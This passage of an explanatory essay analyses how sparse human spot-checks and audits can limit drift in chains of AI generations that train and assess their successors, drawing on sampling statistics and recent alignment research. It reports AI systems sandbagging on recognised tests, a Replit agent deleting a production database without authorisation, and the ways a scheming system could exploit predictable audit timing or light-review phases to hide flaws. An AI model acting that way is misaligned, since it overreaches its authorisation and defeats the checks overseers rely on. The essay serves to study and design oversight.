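# How much sparse human spot-checking can limit drift in long chains of AI systems that train and audit their successors

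## AI chains, drift and what a spot check can show

A bootstrapping chain is a sequence of AI generations in which each one helps to train, supervise or audit the next. People decide what the systems are for, but they can read only a small part of the work that passes between generations, so the systems do most of the checking. How much the human checks can guarantee is partly a question about AI and partly a question about sampling, which factory inspectors, vets and drug regulators faced long before language models existed.

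Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* highlights the company's worry that the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors".

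In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe what a full chain might look like. Agent 0 helps to gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a goal of its own. If the evidence is good enough, people deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. Early on, human researchers assemble the safety assessment themselves. Later the agents assemble it, and the researchers' role shrinks to something like that of a funding body reading the results of a grant. The plan needs a sound Agent 0. Each assessment must also cover an easily overlooked question, which is whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it.

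Suppose a laboratory runs such a chain. Generation N writes 100,000 training examples for generation N+1, grades N+1's answers during training, and drafts the safety assessment that managers use to decide whether to release N+1. Human reviewers read 300 of the training examples. Once released, N+1 does the same work for N+2.

### Drift, and the chance of catching it

Drift is the gap that builds up along the chain between how a generation behaves and what its human principals intended. A principal is the person or institution with the authority to set the goal. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise measure drift from the standard the principal set, which they distinguish from people's interests or ideal preferences.

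*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second, working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. Some tasks in a poisoned benchmark involved self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has verified. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

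In a spot check, a person examines one sampled item. The sampling rate, s, is the share of items that people check, which is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3%, in the example. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) begins its scale of training methods at the other extreme, with a human judgment for every training example, and associates a new source of error with each step away from it. Checking every item is hard to sustain when agents take many steps on their own because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), their actions and outputs arrive faster than overseers can meaningfully review them.

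A person who checks a flawed item may miss the flaw. The detection probability, d, is the chance that they notice it. The effective check rate, h = s × d, is the chance that a given flaw is both in the sample and noticed. If the laboratory's reviewers notice four flaws in five, h is 0.24%, and a given bad training example gets past them more than 997 times in 1,000.

For some flaws, d is zero unless the reviewer looks beyond the text. Li and colleagues give the example of a fabricated reference in a scientific paper, which has authors, a title and a year like a real one, so a reviewer can identify it only by searching the literature. AI monitors have the same limit. If two runs leave identical records and only one has drifted, no monitor confined to the record can classify both correctly, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

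Besides outputs such as training examples, grades or code, people can sample steps of an argument or whole generations. If the safety assessment for N+1 has 200 linked steps and one false step ruins the conclusion, a random check of 20 steps has only a one in ten chance of including the false one. Debate protocols, in which AI systems argue against each other, are designed to direct the human judge to the step that matters. Thoroughly auditing every fifth generation instead probably raises d a good deal, but a chain of 20 generations gets only four such audits.

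### When the reviewers find nothing

Suppose the reviewers read their 300 examples and find no flaw. Assume for now that they notice every flaw they meet, and let p be the failure rate, the true share of flawed examples. The probability that n independent random draws are all sound is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean run of 300 would have a probability of 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and any higher failure rate would make it less likely. The laboratory can therefore reject every failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

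The general formula comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So after n clean checks:

p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and drug-safety staff still use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. At a harm rate of 1%, keeping the risk of a false certificate under 5% takes 299 prompts. AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for this.

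The formula does not depend on the size of the pool. Three hundred clean checks support "below 1%" for 100 million training examples as well as for 100,000, which is why sparse checking is attractive. But a rate below 1% still allows nearly 1,000 flawed examples in a pool of 100,000, and any one of them may be terrible. This is an average-case guarantee, which limits the mean error over many items. A worst-case guarantee would hold for every item, or against a producer that places its errors where the checks are weakest.

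If reviewers catch only a fraction d of flaws, a check finds one with probability p × d, and the upper bound on p rises to 3/(n × d). At d = 0.5, the same 300 clean checks support only a bound of 2%, rather than 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore puts the thoroughness of the search for harm ahead of the arithmetic.

Vets can often estimate what share of infected animals a test will detect. In *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection*, a rapid test had put the original rate of scrapie, a fatal brain disease, at 0.5%. The researchers doubled the rate to 1% because that test alone had found only 61 of 117 infected goats in a separate study. A more thorough examination had found 114 of the 117. Allowing for that sensitivity and the herd's limited size, the researchers calculated a sample of 280 goats for 95% confidence. An AI laboratory could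 similarly estimate d by planting known flaws among the items and counting how many its reviewers report, though planted flaws may be easier to see than real ones.

The 95% is the probability that the check catches a bad batch. The probability that a batch which passed is good also depends on how common bad batches were to begin with. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two quantities for cattle disease in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. In the AI example, suppose that bad generations produce 1% flawed items and good ones none. A generation that passes 300 checks still has about a 5% chance of being bad if half of all generations are bad, and a 31% chance if nine in ten are.

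A clean sample is also weak evidence of whether the harm rate has changed, which matters for drift. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If the reviewers find a flaw, they can no longer claim that the rate is below 1%, but they haven't shown that it exceeds 1%, a point that *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes about animal testing. A plan that allows one flaw from the outset needs about 475 checks to support a claim of "below 1%".

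### Twenty generations instead of one

Each new generation is another chance for a bad batch to pass. With 300 checks, a generation with a 1% failure rate passes about 5% of the time. If reviewers checked 20 such generations and the results were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The remedy is to split the permitted error. If the laboratory wants at most a 5% chance of passing any bad generation among G, it allows each generation a chance of 0.05/G. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the G shares add up to 5% at most, even if the generations influence each other. Each generation then needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05/G, which gives

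n ≈ ln(G/0.05)/p.

For 20 generations and p = 1%, ln 400 is 5.99, so reviewers need about 600 clean checks per generation instead of 300. Dividing by d again allows for flaws that they overlook. The formula produces these workloads, with perfect detection:

| Generations in the chain | Checks per generation to support "below 1%" | "below 0.1%" | "below 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
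| 20 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 760 | 7,600 | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,900 | 99,000 |

Under independence, the number of checks needed per generation depends much more on how rare the flaw is than on how long the chain is. Going from 20 generations to 1,000 increases the number by about two-thirds, while making the flaw ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. At ten minutes a check, 600 checks take 100 hours, which a small team can manage. 60,000 checks take 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person, and must be repeated every generation.

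A spot check can miss flaws even when they are not very rare. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Someone who looked up every reference in 300 random papers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no such case. Audits of whole generations provide even less evidence, because there are so few of them. If four thorough audits find no flaws, they show, at 95% confidence, only that no more than about 53% of generations are flawed.

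All of this limits the flaws that each generation passes on. The spacing of human checkpoints depends on whether inherited flaws then grow or fade along the chain, which is a separate matter.

### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation used four assumptions. Vets make similar ones (that the test is perfect, that every animal is at equal risk and that every animal is equally likely to be tested), but Meletis and colleagues say these usually don't hold.

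1. Reviewers sample at random. Reading the first 300 examples, or the 300 that generation N's own summary recommends, supports no bound at all. Vets sometimes depart from equal chances on purpose and test the animals at greatest risk, which helps if they know where the risk lies. The sample also speaks only for the pool it came from. A clean sample of training examples leaves open how N+1 will behave with customers.

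2. Failures are independent. A simple random draw secures this for a fixed pool. The trouble starts when reviewers take items in clumps, since, as Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains for cows from one herd, similar items carry less information than their number suggests. It also starts when the laboratory extends the result to outputs that a shared cause could spoil together.

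3. The detection probability stays fixed. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt it: training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. If d slipped from 0.9 to 0.1 over some generations, 300 clean checks would look the same every time, while the failure rate that they exclude rose from about 1.1% to about 10%.

4. The producer cannot tell which items people will check. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests that they recognise. The laboratory can protect finished training data by drawing the sample only after generation N has written everything, with random numbers out of its reach. That does not work for live behaviour, where a model may recognise the test while it is running.

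The third assumption looks the hardest to secure in an AI chain, because training has, in effect, selected for flaws that reviewers don't notice. A laboratory can fix its sampling by changing the procedure, but it can't make reviewers notice these flaws by telling them to.

Schemes for sparse checking, from a 1943 plan for factory lines to the review routines of AI laboratories in 2026, handle these assumptions in very different ways. Four questions make them comparable:

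- What do people check?
- How does their workload grow as the chain gets longer or the flaws get rarer?
- What does the scheme guarantee, and is that an average-case or a worst-case guarantee?
- Which assumption does the guarantee need?

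## Human checkpoints along a chain: how often is often enough

Thorough audits are expensive, so a laboratory with a long chain can run only a few and has to choose where to put them. Li and colleagues, in their unrefereed preprint of October 2026, work out a rule for spacing them. Their rule is for an AI agent on a long task, where someone compares the work with the intended goal at each checkpoint, but the arithmetic is the same if each step is a whole generation.

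### The longest stretch without a check

A step can be any fixed unit of work, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Mistakes that the agent repairs within the cycle don't count. Suppose that, as long as everything so far is correct, the next step is correct with probability at least r. A stretch of L steps that starts from a correct state is then correct throughout with probability at least r^L. If the designers want that probability to reach a target t before anyone intervenes, they need r^L ≥ t. Taking logarithms gives the longest stretch they can allow:

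L* = ln t / ln r, rounded down.

For r = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so a check is needed at least every 13 steps. The steps need not be independent, because r is conditional on the earlier ones having gone well.

The answer is sensitive to both r and the target. With r = 0.99 the stretch between checks lengthens to 68 steps, and with r = 0.95 but a target of 0.9 it shrinks to two. Li and colleagues expect r to rise as systems become more capable, which would let designers space the checks further apart. That seems right for competence, but a step is correct only if it also serves the intended goal, and a more capable system may not be more reliable at that.

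Some evidence suggests that a constant r is reasonable for competence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, completed half of the software tasks that take skilled people about 55 minutes and 80% of those that take about 20 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human work were constant, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take 55 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or just under 18 minutes.

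A 50% target sounds poor, but it describes the work before the checkpoint. Li and colleagues assume that a checkpoint leaves correct work alone and that it detects and repairs faulty work with probability at least c. After the checkpoint, the work is correct with probability at least

r^L + (1 − r^L) × c.

For stretches of 13 steps, 0.95^13 is 0.513. If c is 0.99, the formula gives 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or 0.99513. A task of 100 steps needs eight checkpoints, including one at the end, so the chance that at least one of them leaves an error behind is at most 1 − 0.99513^8, or 3.83%.

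That reassurance depends mostly on the 99% figure, which Li and colleagues chose for illustration. If the checkpoints repair nine faulty stretches in ten, each checkpoint leaves correct work with probability 0.9513, and the bound on the whole task rises to 33%. The calculation also assumes that checkpoints never damage correct work, but Li and colleagues say that people sometimes turn correct AI output into wrong output. If that happened to one correct stretch in 100, the bound would rise from 3.83% to 7.7%.

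A longer chain needs more checkpoints, and they must be more reliable. The number of checkpoints rises in proportion to the chain's length, so a chain of 1,000 steps needs 77 instead of eight. Even with 77 checkpoints, the bound at c = 0.99 is 31%. To bring it back to 3.83%, the checkpoints could miss only about one faulty stretch in 1,000, instead of one in 100.

The guarantee covers only the chance that any error gets past a checkpoint, not how bad the error might be. It also requires r and c to hold in every situation the system may meet. If an agent hides its errors where reviewers are weakest, c must be measured on such an agent, which is much harder than measuring it on unintentional errors.

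### Why a single check at the end seems to do better

The same formula gives a strange result if people check only once, after step 100. By then the work almost certainly contains an error, but the final check repairs it with probability 0.99, so the bound is (1 − 0.95^100) × 0.01, or 0.99%. That is about a quarter of the figure for eight checkpoints. Other spacings follow the same pattern:

| Steps between checks | Checks in 100 steps | Bound if c = 0.99 | Bound if c = 0.9 |
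|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 13 | 8 | 3.8% | 33% |
| 25 | 4 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% | 9.9% |

The rows of the table measure different events, so the smaller bound for a single check does not show that checking less often is better. With eight checkpoints, the bound counts a failure whenever any checkpoint lets an error through, even if a later one repairs it, while with a single check it counts only errors that remain at the end. Li and colleagues point this out and say that the bounds alone cannot rank the two schedules. Assuming that the last checkpoint repairs old errors as readily as new ones, the chance that the finished work is wrong comes out at about 0.4% with eight checkpoints, which is lower than with a single check.

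In the model, a check also has the same chance of success however much error has built up. A reviewer who faces 100 steps with perhaps five errors in them has the same 99% chance of putting everything right as one who faces 13 steps. If instead steps go wrong independently and the reviewer has to find each wrong step separately, with a 99% chance for each, then every step has a 0.05 × 0.01 chance of ending up wrong. The chance of at least one remaining error in 100 steps is then 4.9% at any spacing, so waiting longer between checks no longer has an advantage.

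It becomes a disadvantage if errors make later errors more likely. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's earlier mistakes raised its error rate on later steps, although a Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

Finally, a check at the end comes too late to prevent harm done on the way. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it had no authorisation to make changes. Li and colleagues count a repair as a success only if nothing irreversible has gone wrong, but that makes 99% an implausible figure for a final check on any task where such harm is possible. They advise checking before every serious irreversible action, whatever the formula allows. In a chain of AI generations, the release of a new model is an obvious candidate for such a check.

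### When drift grows between audits

This model treats each step as either correct or incorrect, but drift along a chain is more a matter of degree. The need for audits depends on how much drift each generation passes on. The simple model below illustrates this dependence and is not a published result.

Each generation's drift is its predecessor's drift, D, multiplied by a growth factor, a, plus a fixed amount of new error, e. People audit whole generations, chosen at random. Whenever an auditor notices the drift, the laboratory repairs that generation and its drift returns to zero. The effective check rate, h, is the chance of such a reset in any one generation.

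The next generation's drift is therefore zero with probability h, and aD + e with probability 1 − h. If the mean drift now is m, the mean one generation later is

(1 − h) × (a × m + e).

Each generation multiplies the existing mean by a(1 − h) and adds a little more. If a(1 − h) is below 1, the mean settles at the level where it no longer changes:

m = (1 − h)e / (1 − a(1 − h)).

If a(1 − h) is 1 or more, the mean grows without limit.

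When a = 1, errors add up without growing or fading, so drift reaches 100e after 100 generations without audits. If people audit 10% of generations and notice drift 80% of the time, h is 0.08 and mean drift settles at 0.92e/0.08, or 11.5e, far less than without audits.

With a = 1.1, the mean stays bounded only if h exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, which is 9.1%. At d = 0.8, people have to audit more than 11% of generations.

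A bounded mean can still hide extreme cases, so the variance, which measures the spread around the mean, matters too. Its calculation involves the square of the drift, and therefore the square of the growth factor. The variance stays bounded only if a²(1 − h) is below 1. For a = 1.1 this requires h to exceed 1 − 1/1.21, or 17.4%, which means auditing 22% of generations. The minimum rates rise quickly with the growth factor and with poorer detection:

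| Growth factor a | Mean bounded, d = 0.8 | Variance bounded, d = 0.8 | Mean bounded, d = 0.4 | Variance bounded, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6% | 12% | 12% | 23% |
| 1.1 | 11% | 22% | 23% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 69% | 83% | impossible |
| 2 | 63% | 94% | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that auditing every single generation would not be enough.

When the audit rate is just above the minimum, drift is bounded but very large. With a = 1.1 and d = 0.8, mean drift settles at about 161e when 12% of generations are audited, 8.8e at 22%, and 1.8e at 50%.

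Even then, the guarantee covers only average drift. Suppose people audit 20% of generations, so that h is 0.16 and mean drift is about 11e. The chance that a generation has gone at least 30 generations without a reset is 0.84^30, or roughly one in 190, and its drift is then at least 164e. As long as h is below 1 and a is above 1, drift can exceed any limit. The thresholds apply to endless chains, and in a short chain, auditing below them can still limit drift. After 20 generations with a = 1.1, drift without audits is 57e, while auditing 10% of generations, slightly below the long-run threshold, holds the average to about 21e.

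Evenly spaced audits do better than random ones because random selection sometimes leaves a long gap. For a = 1.1 and d = 0.8, an audit every 16 generations keeps the mean bounded, and one every eight keeps the variance bounded. These schedules audit 6% and 12.5% of generations, compared with the 11% and 22% needed under random selection. However, a fixed timetable lets a scheming system know when to behave. A laboratory could instead pick one generation at random from each block, which limits the gaps without revealing in advance which generation will be audited.

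The model's weakest assumption is probably that d is constant. Large drift may be easier to notice than small drift, in which case resets come when they are most useful. But a generation that has drifted far may also be better at concealing it.

### What an auditor cannot find in the record

Some drift, like the fabricated reference described earlier, is invisible to an auditor who reads only the system's own record. Li and colleagues construct a case in which a coding agent is told to update service A but can reach it only through an alias, which may point to A or to a different service, B. The agent runs the same program, receives the same responses and leaves the same log either way, but if the alias points to B, it has updated the wrong service.

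Li and colleagues give a short, hard-to-fault proof that no monitor confined to the log can judge both runs correctly. They say that someone has to establish whether such pairs of runs occur in each particular deployment. In the example, reliable proof of the service's identity would be enough to tell the two runs apart. The argument doesn't rule out a monitor that is right nearly all the time, or statistical guarantees about narrower kinds of drift.

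The proof also doesn't show that the missing information has to come from a person, since an automatic lookup in a trustworthy register would work. The preprint's larger claim, that human judgment is indispensable, rests instead on the premise that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goal. That premise may well be true, but it concerns legitimacy and does not follow from the theorem.

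The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works, so it also covers human auditors. If they read only the logs, their effective check rate for this kind of drift is zero, even if they audit every generation.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether a system will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can answer for all programs. They conclude that checking has to continue while a system runs. The theorem is weaker support for this than it may seem, because it concerns an unlimited future and a very wide class of programs. It might still be possible to certify one particular system for the next 1,000 steps, and the theorem doesn't show how often to check.

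### Do chains compound their errors or correct them?

At a = 0.9, drift settles at 10e without any audits. At a = 1.1, it grows without limit unless people audit more than a tenth of all generations. A modest difference in a therefore determines whether sparse human audits are needed to keep drift bounded or only reduce it further, and researchers disagree about whether a is above or below 1.

The hopeful view goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose argument Jeremy Gillen (2025) quotes and attacks in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Christiano considers a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction by its overseers and helps with it. It may understand their preferences imperfectly, but it knows they would prefer a better approximation to a worse one, so it tries to build successors that share their preferences more closely. On this view, small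 errors shrink with each generation, as a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom.

Greenblatt takes up the idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is about handing nearly all safety work to AI systems. He calls the favourable region a "Basin of Good Deference". To be in it, AIs need not only corrigibility but also the competence and judgment to make their successors better at the same job, and people have no effective way to check much of that work. The post mostly assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently under test. It also says that keeping the chain in the basin might take anything from negligible effort to ten times the effort spent making the systems more capable.

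Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that such AIs would manage the risks at over 90% given a good start, even with only about a month available. He is less sure they would get that start. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he calls the situation unclear and thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin is very hard to get into.

If he is right, a depends on the amount of drift. It is below 1 while drift is small and may exceed 1 once drift is large. Audits would then be most useful early on, to make sure the chain starts inside the basin, and after any change big enough to push it out. Rare extreme cases would matter more than the average, because a chain that has left the basin has no tendency to return.

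Gillen objects that people can steer towards the bottom only while they can see what is wrong. He compares the task to designing a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, with only a lake for testing. The builders can find and fix leaks and poor handling on the lake, but the weaknesses that only a storm would expose remain, however many trips they make. The storm stands for the stage at which an AI has done years' worth of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen adds that training a model against a fault may remove the visible behaviour, and with it the evidence, while leaving the cause in place.

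He accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, but considers this route to a lastingly corrigible AI almost certain to fail. He bases that judgment on imagined failure modes, and he admits that this method can mislead in either direction. The argument still has force because it shows how a chain could appear to have *a* below 1. The drift that auditors can measure would shrink with every generation while the rest continued unobserved.

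Anthropic does not take either side. In the essay cited earlier, which warns that misalignment could compound, it also says that models might prove aligned enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't find any. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which course they are on.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models drift in a third way. In this theoretical model, alignment erodes in proportion to the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to verify, and it erodes faster when AI systems verify each other. The loss does not depend on how much drift there already is. In the terms used here, e rises over time, but a does not exceed 1. Audits at a fixed rate would not contain this drift either. With a = 1 and h = 0.08, mean drift would rise with e, at around 11.5 times its size.

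Nobody seems to have published a measurement of *a* over several real generations of frontier models. The closest evidence comes from experiments on small open models, and it is mixed.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to prefer owls. They had it write number sequences, discarded everything except digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. That copy wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations in three separate lineages. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate was 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, a factor of about 0.9 per generation after the first step. The researchers had picked two of the three starting models because more of their output survived the filter, so these figures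 are not a general estimate. They also report that in a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, seven traits mostly faded or held steady.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found the opposite tendency. They repeatedly trained two 14-billion-parameter models on their own output, using each updated model as the teacher for the next round. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 26% to 94% in one and from 31% to 97% in the other, while their performance on mathematics and instruction following held up. Randomly generated harmless training prompts had no such effect. The rise shows that drift can accumulate in a chain, but it does not determine the value of *a*, because a steady supply of new error would also produce a rising curve. Each round was also only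 a small update to the same model, which is very different from developing a new generation.

The results may differ partly because Vo and colleagues went back to the same clean model each time, which works as a partial reset, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues carried on from the altered one. A steady share of human-written training data may hold drift back in a similar way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin (2026) studied a single step from teacher to student and found that the choice of training data changes how much misalignment the student inherits. All this suggests that *a* depends partly on how a laboratory trains its models.

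Measuring drift would require a fixed point of comparison. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, compares every cycle with the initial model instead of the previous one, so that slow drift is detectable even when each cycle changes little. Its cycles revise a model's prompts and do not train new generations, but the principle would also apply to chains of trained successors. The comparison would still miss any fault that the initial model already had.

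It would also have to measure the models' internal activity, not just their behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede a conversation, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving original on every prompt.

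## Factory inspection: Dodge's sampling plan of 1943

The weakness of an audit rate fixed in advance is that people keep checking just as rarely after they find something wrong. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an American pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for factory lines in which what inspectors find determines how much they check next. The plan, known as CSP-1, was the first continuous sampling plan, and Dodge calculated how many defects would still reach the customer under it.

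Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, set out Dodge's rules:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen so that the sample is unbiased.
3. After finding a defective item, go back to inspecting everything until i items in a row are good again.
4. Repair or replace every defective item found.

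The sampling rate is f while inspection is light. The overall rate, s, is higher because it includes the stretches of full inspection. The example below uses f = 5% and i = 100.

### How much gets through a steady process

Dodge assumed a steady process, in which every item has the same probability p of being defective, independently of the others. He also assumed that inspectors notice every defect in the items they inspect.

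Light inspection ends when inspectors sample a defective item. Each item is both sampled and defective with probability fp, so this phase lasts 1/(fp) items on average.

The length of full inspection takes a little more work. Let E(k) be the average number of items it takes to see k good ones in a row. Inspectors first need k − 1 in a row, and then look at one more item. With probability p that item is defective and they start again, so E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + p × E(k). Solving this step by step from E(0) = 0 gives the average length of full inspection:

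E(i) = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i).

People inspect every item in this phase and a fraction f in the light phase. Dividing the items inspected in one cycle by all the items in it, and simplifying, gives the average share inspected:

s = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

Only uninspected items can still be defective when they leave the factory, and a share p of them are. The outgoing defect rate is therefore p(1 − s). Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the same formulas in a survey of these plans. For the example plan they produce these figures:

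| Defect rate p in production | Average share inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

The outgoing defect rate is highest when p is moderate. There are few defects to let through when p is low, and inspectors rarely see 100 good items in a row when p is high, so they inspect and repair nearly everything. At the peak, near p = 2.5%, an average cycle has about 463 items under full inspection and 800 under light inspection. Inspectors check 40 of those 800, and the other 760 contain 19 defective items, so about 1.5% of the cycle's 1,263 items go out defective.

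ASTM (2021), a standards body, defines this peak as the average outgoing quality limit. The factory can rely on this limit without knowing p, because no steady p can produce a higher outgoing defect rate. The guarantee covers the long-run average, not any particular batch.

A stricter limit requires a longer clean run. With f still at 5%, a limit of 0.1% requires a run of about 1,500 good items, and a limit of 0.01% about 15,000. A factory with a true defect rate of 1% would practically never see 1,500 good items in a row, so its inspectors would check every item indefinitely. The plan saves labour only if production already nearly meets the limit.

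### If defects come only while inspection is light

An average of 19 defective items escape in each cycle, both at the peak and at any other p. Each defective item that arrives during light inspection has a one in 20 chance of being sampled, so on average inspectors find the twentieth, after 19 have escaped. In general, the average number that escape is 1/f − 1. The defect rate only determines how many items those 19 are spread over.

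That makes it easy to see what happens without a steady process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit, though a different one from Dodge's. The worst outgoing rate comes from packing the 19 escaped defects into the shortest possible cycle. Full inspection takes at least i items, all of them good. Light inspection is shortest if every item in it is defective, and then it lasts 1/f items on average. The limit is therefore

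(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i).

For the example plan this is 19/120, or 15.8%, more than ten times the limit for a steady process. The inspectors followed the same rules and checked 101 of every 120 items, or 84%, but every item they skipped was defective.

Hryniewicz reports that critics often call these conditions unrealistic. In White (1965), the limit is a bound that depends on what "Nature" is allowed to do to the process. Hryniewicz repeats White's image of the unrestricted case, an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outwit the inspector. In Hillier's milder 1964 model, production runs at an acceptable defect rate and then jumps once to a bad one. By his formula, the jump lets through at most 17 or 18 more defective items, on average, than the 1.5% limit would allow, so a single breakdown does limited damage. To reach 15.8%, production has to recover whenever full inspection starts and fail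 again whenever it stops.

Even Lieberman's limit holds only if the demon doesn't know which items inspectors will pick. Hryniewicz lists inspecting every twentieth item as an acceptable sampling method, but a demon that knew the pattern could make the other 19 defective and never be caught, so 95% of outgoing items would be defective.

Protecting against the demon through more checking alone takes a lot of work. To bring the worst case down to 1.5%, the factory would need a clean run of about 1,250 items instead of 100, or a light rate of 39% instead of 5%. Looking backwards after finding a defect takes less work. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, studied changes to what inspectors do when they find a defect. In one version, which Hryniewicz describes, inspectors check one random item from each block of 20, and if it is defective they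 inspect the rest of that block too. This cuts the worst case from 15.8% to 8.4% for at most 19 extra checks per cycle. If every item in a block is defective, the sampled item is certain to be defective and inspectors repair the whole block, so the demon does best with about six defects per block.

### Full review after a flaw, light review after a clean run

The plan is easy to apply to an AI chain. Reviewers would read everything that generation N writes for its successor until they find 100 sound examples in a row. They would then read a random 5% of the examples, and return to full review as soon as they find a flaw.

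tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post, proposes something similar for code written by AI agents. People would review a sample from each batch of proposed changes. If too many were defective, a person would review all the rest of the batch and audit what the same workflow had recently contributed. Rules for switching between levels of review would let a workflow earn lighter checks. This is a proposal for batches and not Dodge's plan item by item. It also isn't evidence of how well such a scheme works on agents, but the backward audit is a sensible borrowing. An AI laboratory could do the same with training data if it held each block back until the check was complete.

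Even the light phase requires more reading than the laboratory example, where people read 300 of 100,000 training examples. At f = 5%, they would read at least 5,000. With a light rate of 0.3% and the same clean run of 100, an average of 332 flawed examples would get through before reviewers found one. The limit would be about 3.5% for a steady process and 77% in Lieberman's case.

The demon is also less far-fetched here than on a factory line. It needs to know only whether review is full or light, so keeping the random draw secret does not stop it. Australia's border inspections show how a producer might know. According to *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, from the government's agricultural research bureau, ABARES, importers with a consistently clean record can qualify for fewer inspections under a scheme of this type. An importer that learns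 it has qualified also learns that a careless shipment is now less likely to be inspected. An AI system might infer the same about its own work from how many corrections it receives or how long they take to arrive.

Failures could also concentrate in the light phase without anyone intending it. This would happen if a laboratory gave its agents harder work after a clean run, or if any shared fault made errors cluster.

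Inheritance has a similar effect when people check whole generations. Dodge's rule also works for batches, and SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* calls this variant skip-lot sampling. A laboratory might audit every generation until five in a row are sound, and then a random one in four. With perfect audits, the formulas give a limit of about 10% flawed generations for a steady process and 33% in Lieberman's case. But generations can inherit flaws, so once a serious one appears during light auditing, the generations after it are likely to be flawed too. On average, three get through before an audit catches one. Dodge's rules would repair only the one caught and leave the other three in use, so the laboratory would have to go back to the last sound generation. The limits also apply to an endless production run, while a chain of 20 generations may end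 after one or two cycles of full and light auditing.

### Where full review fails

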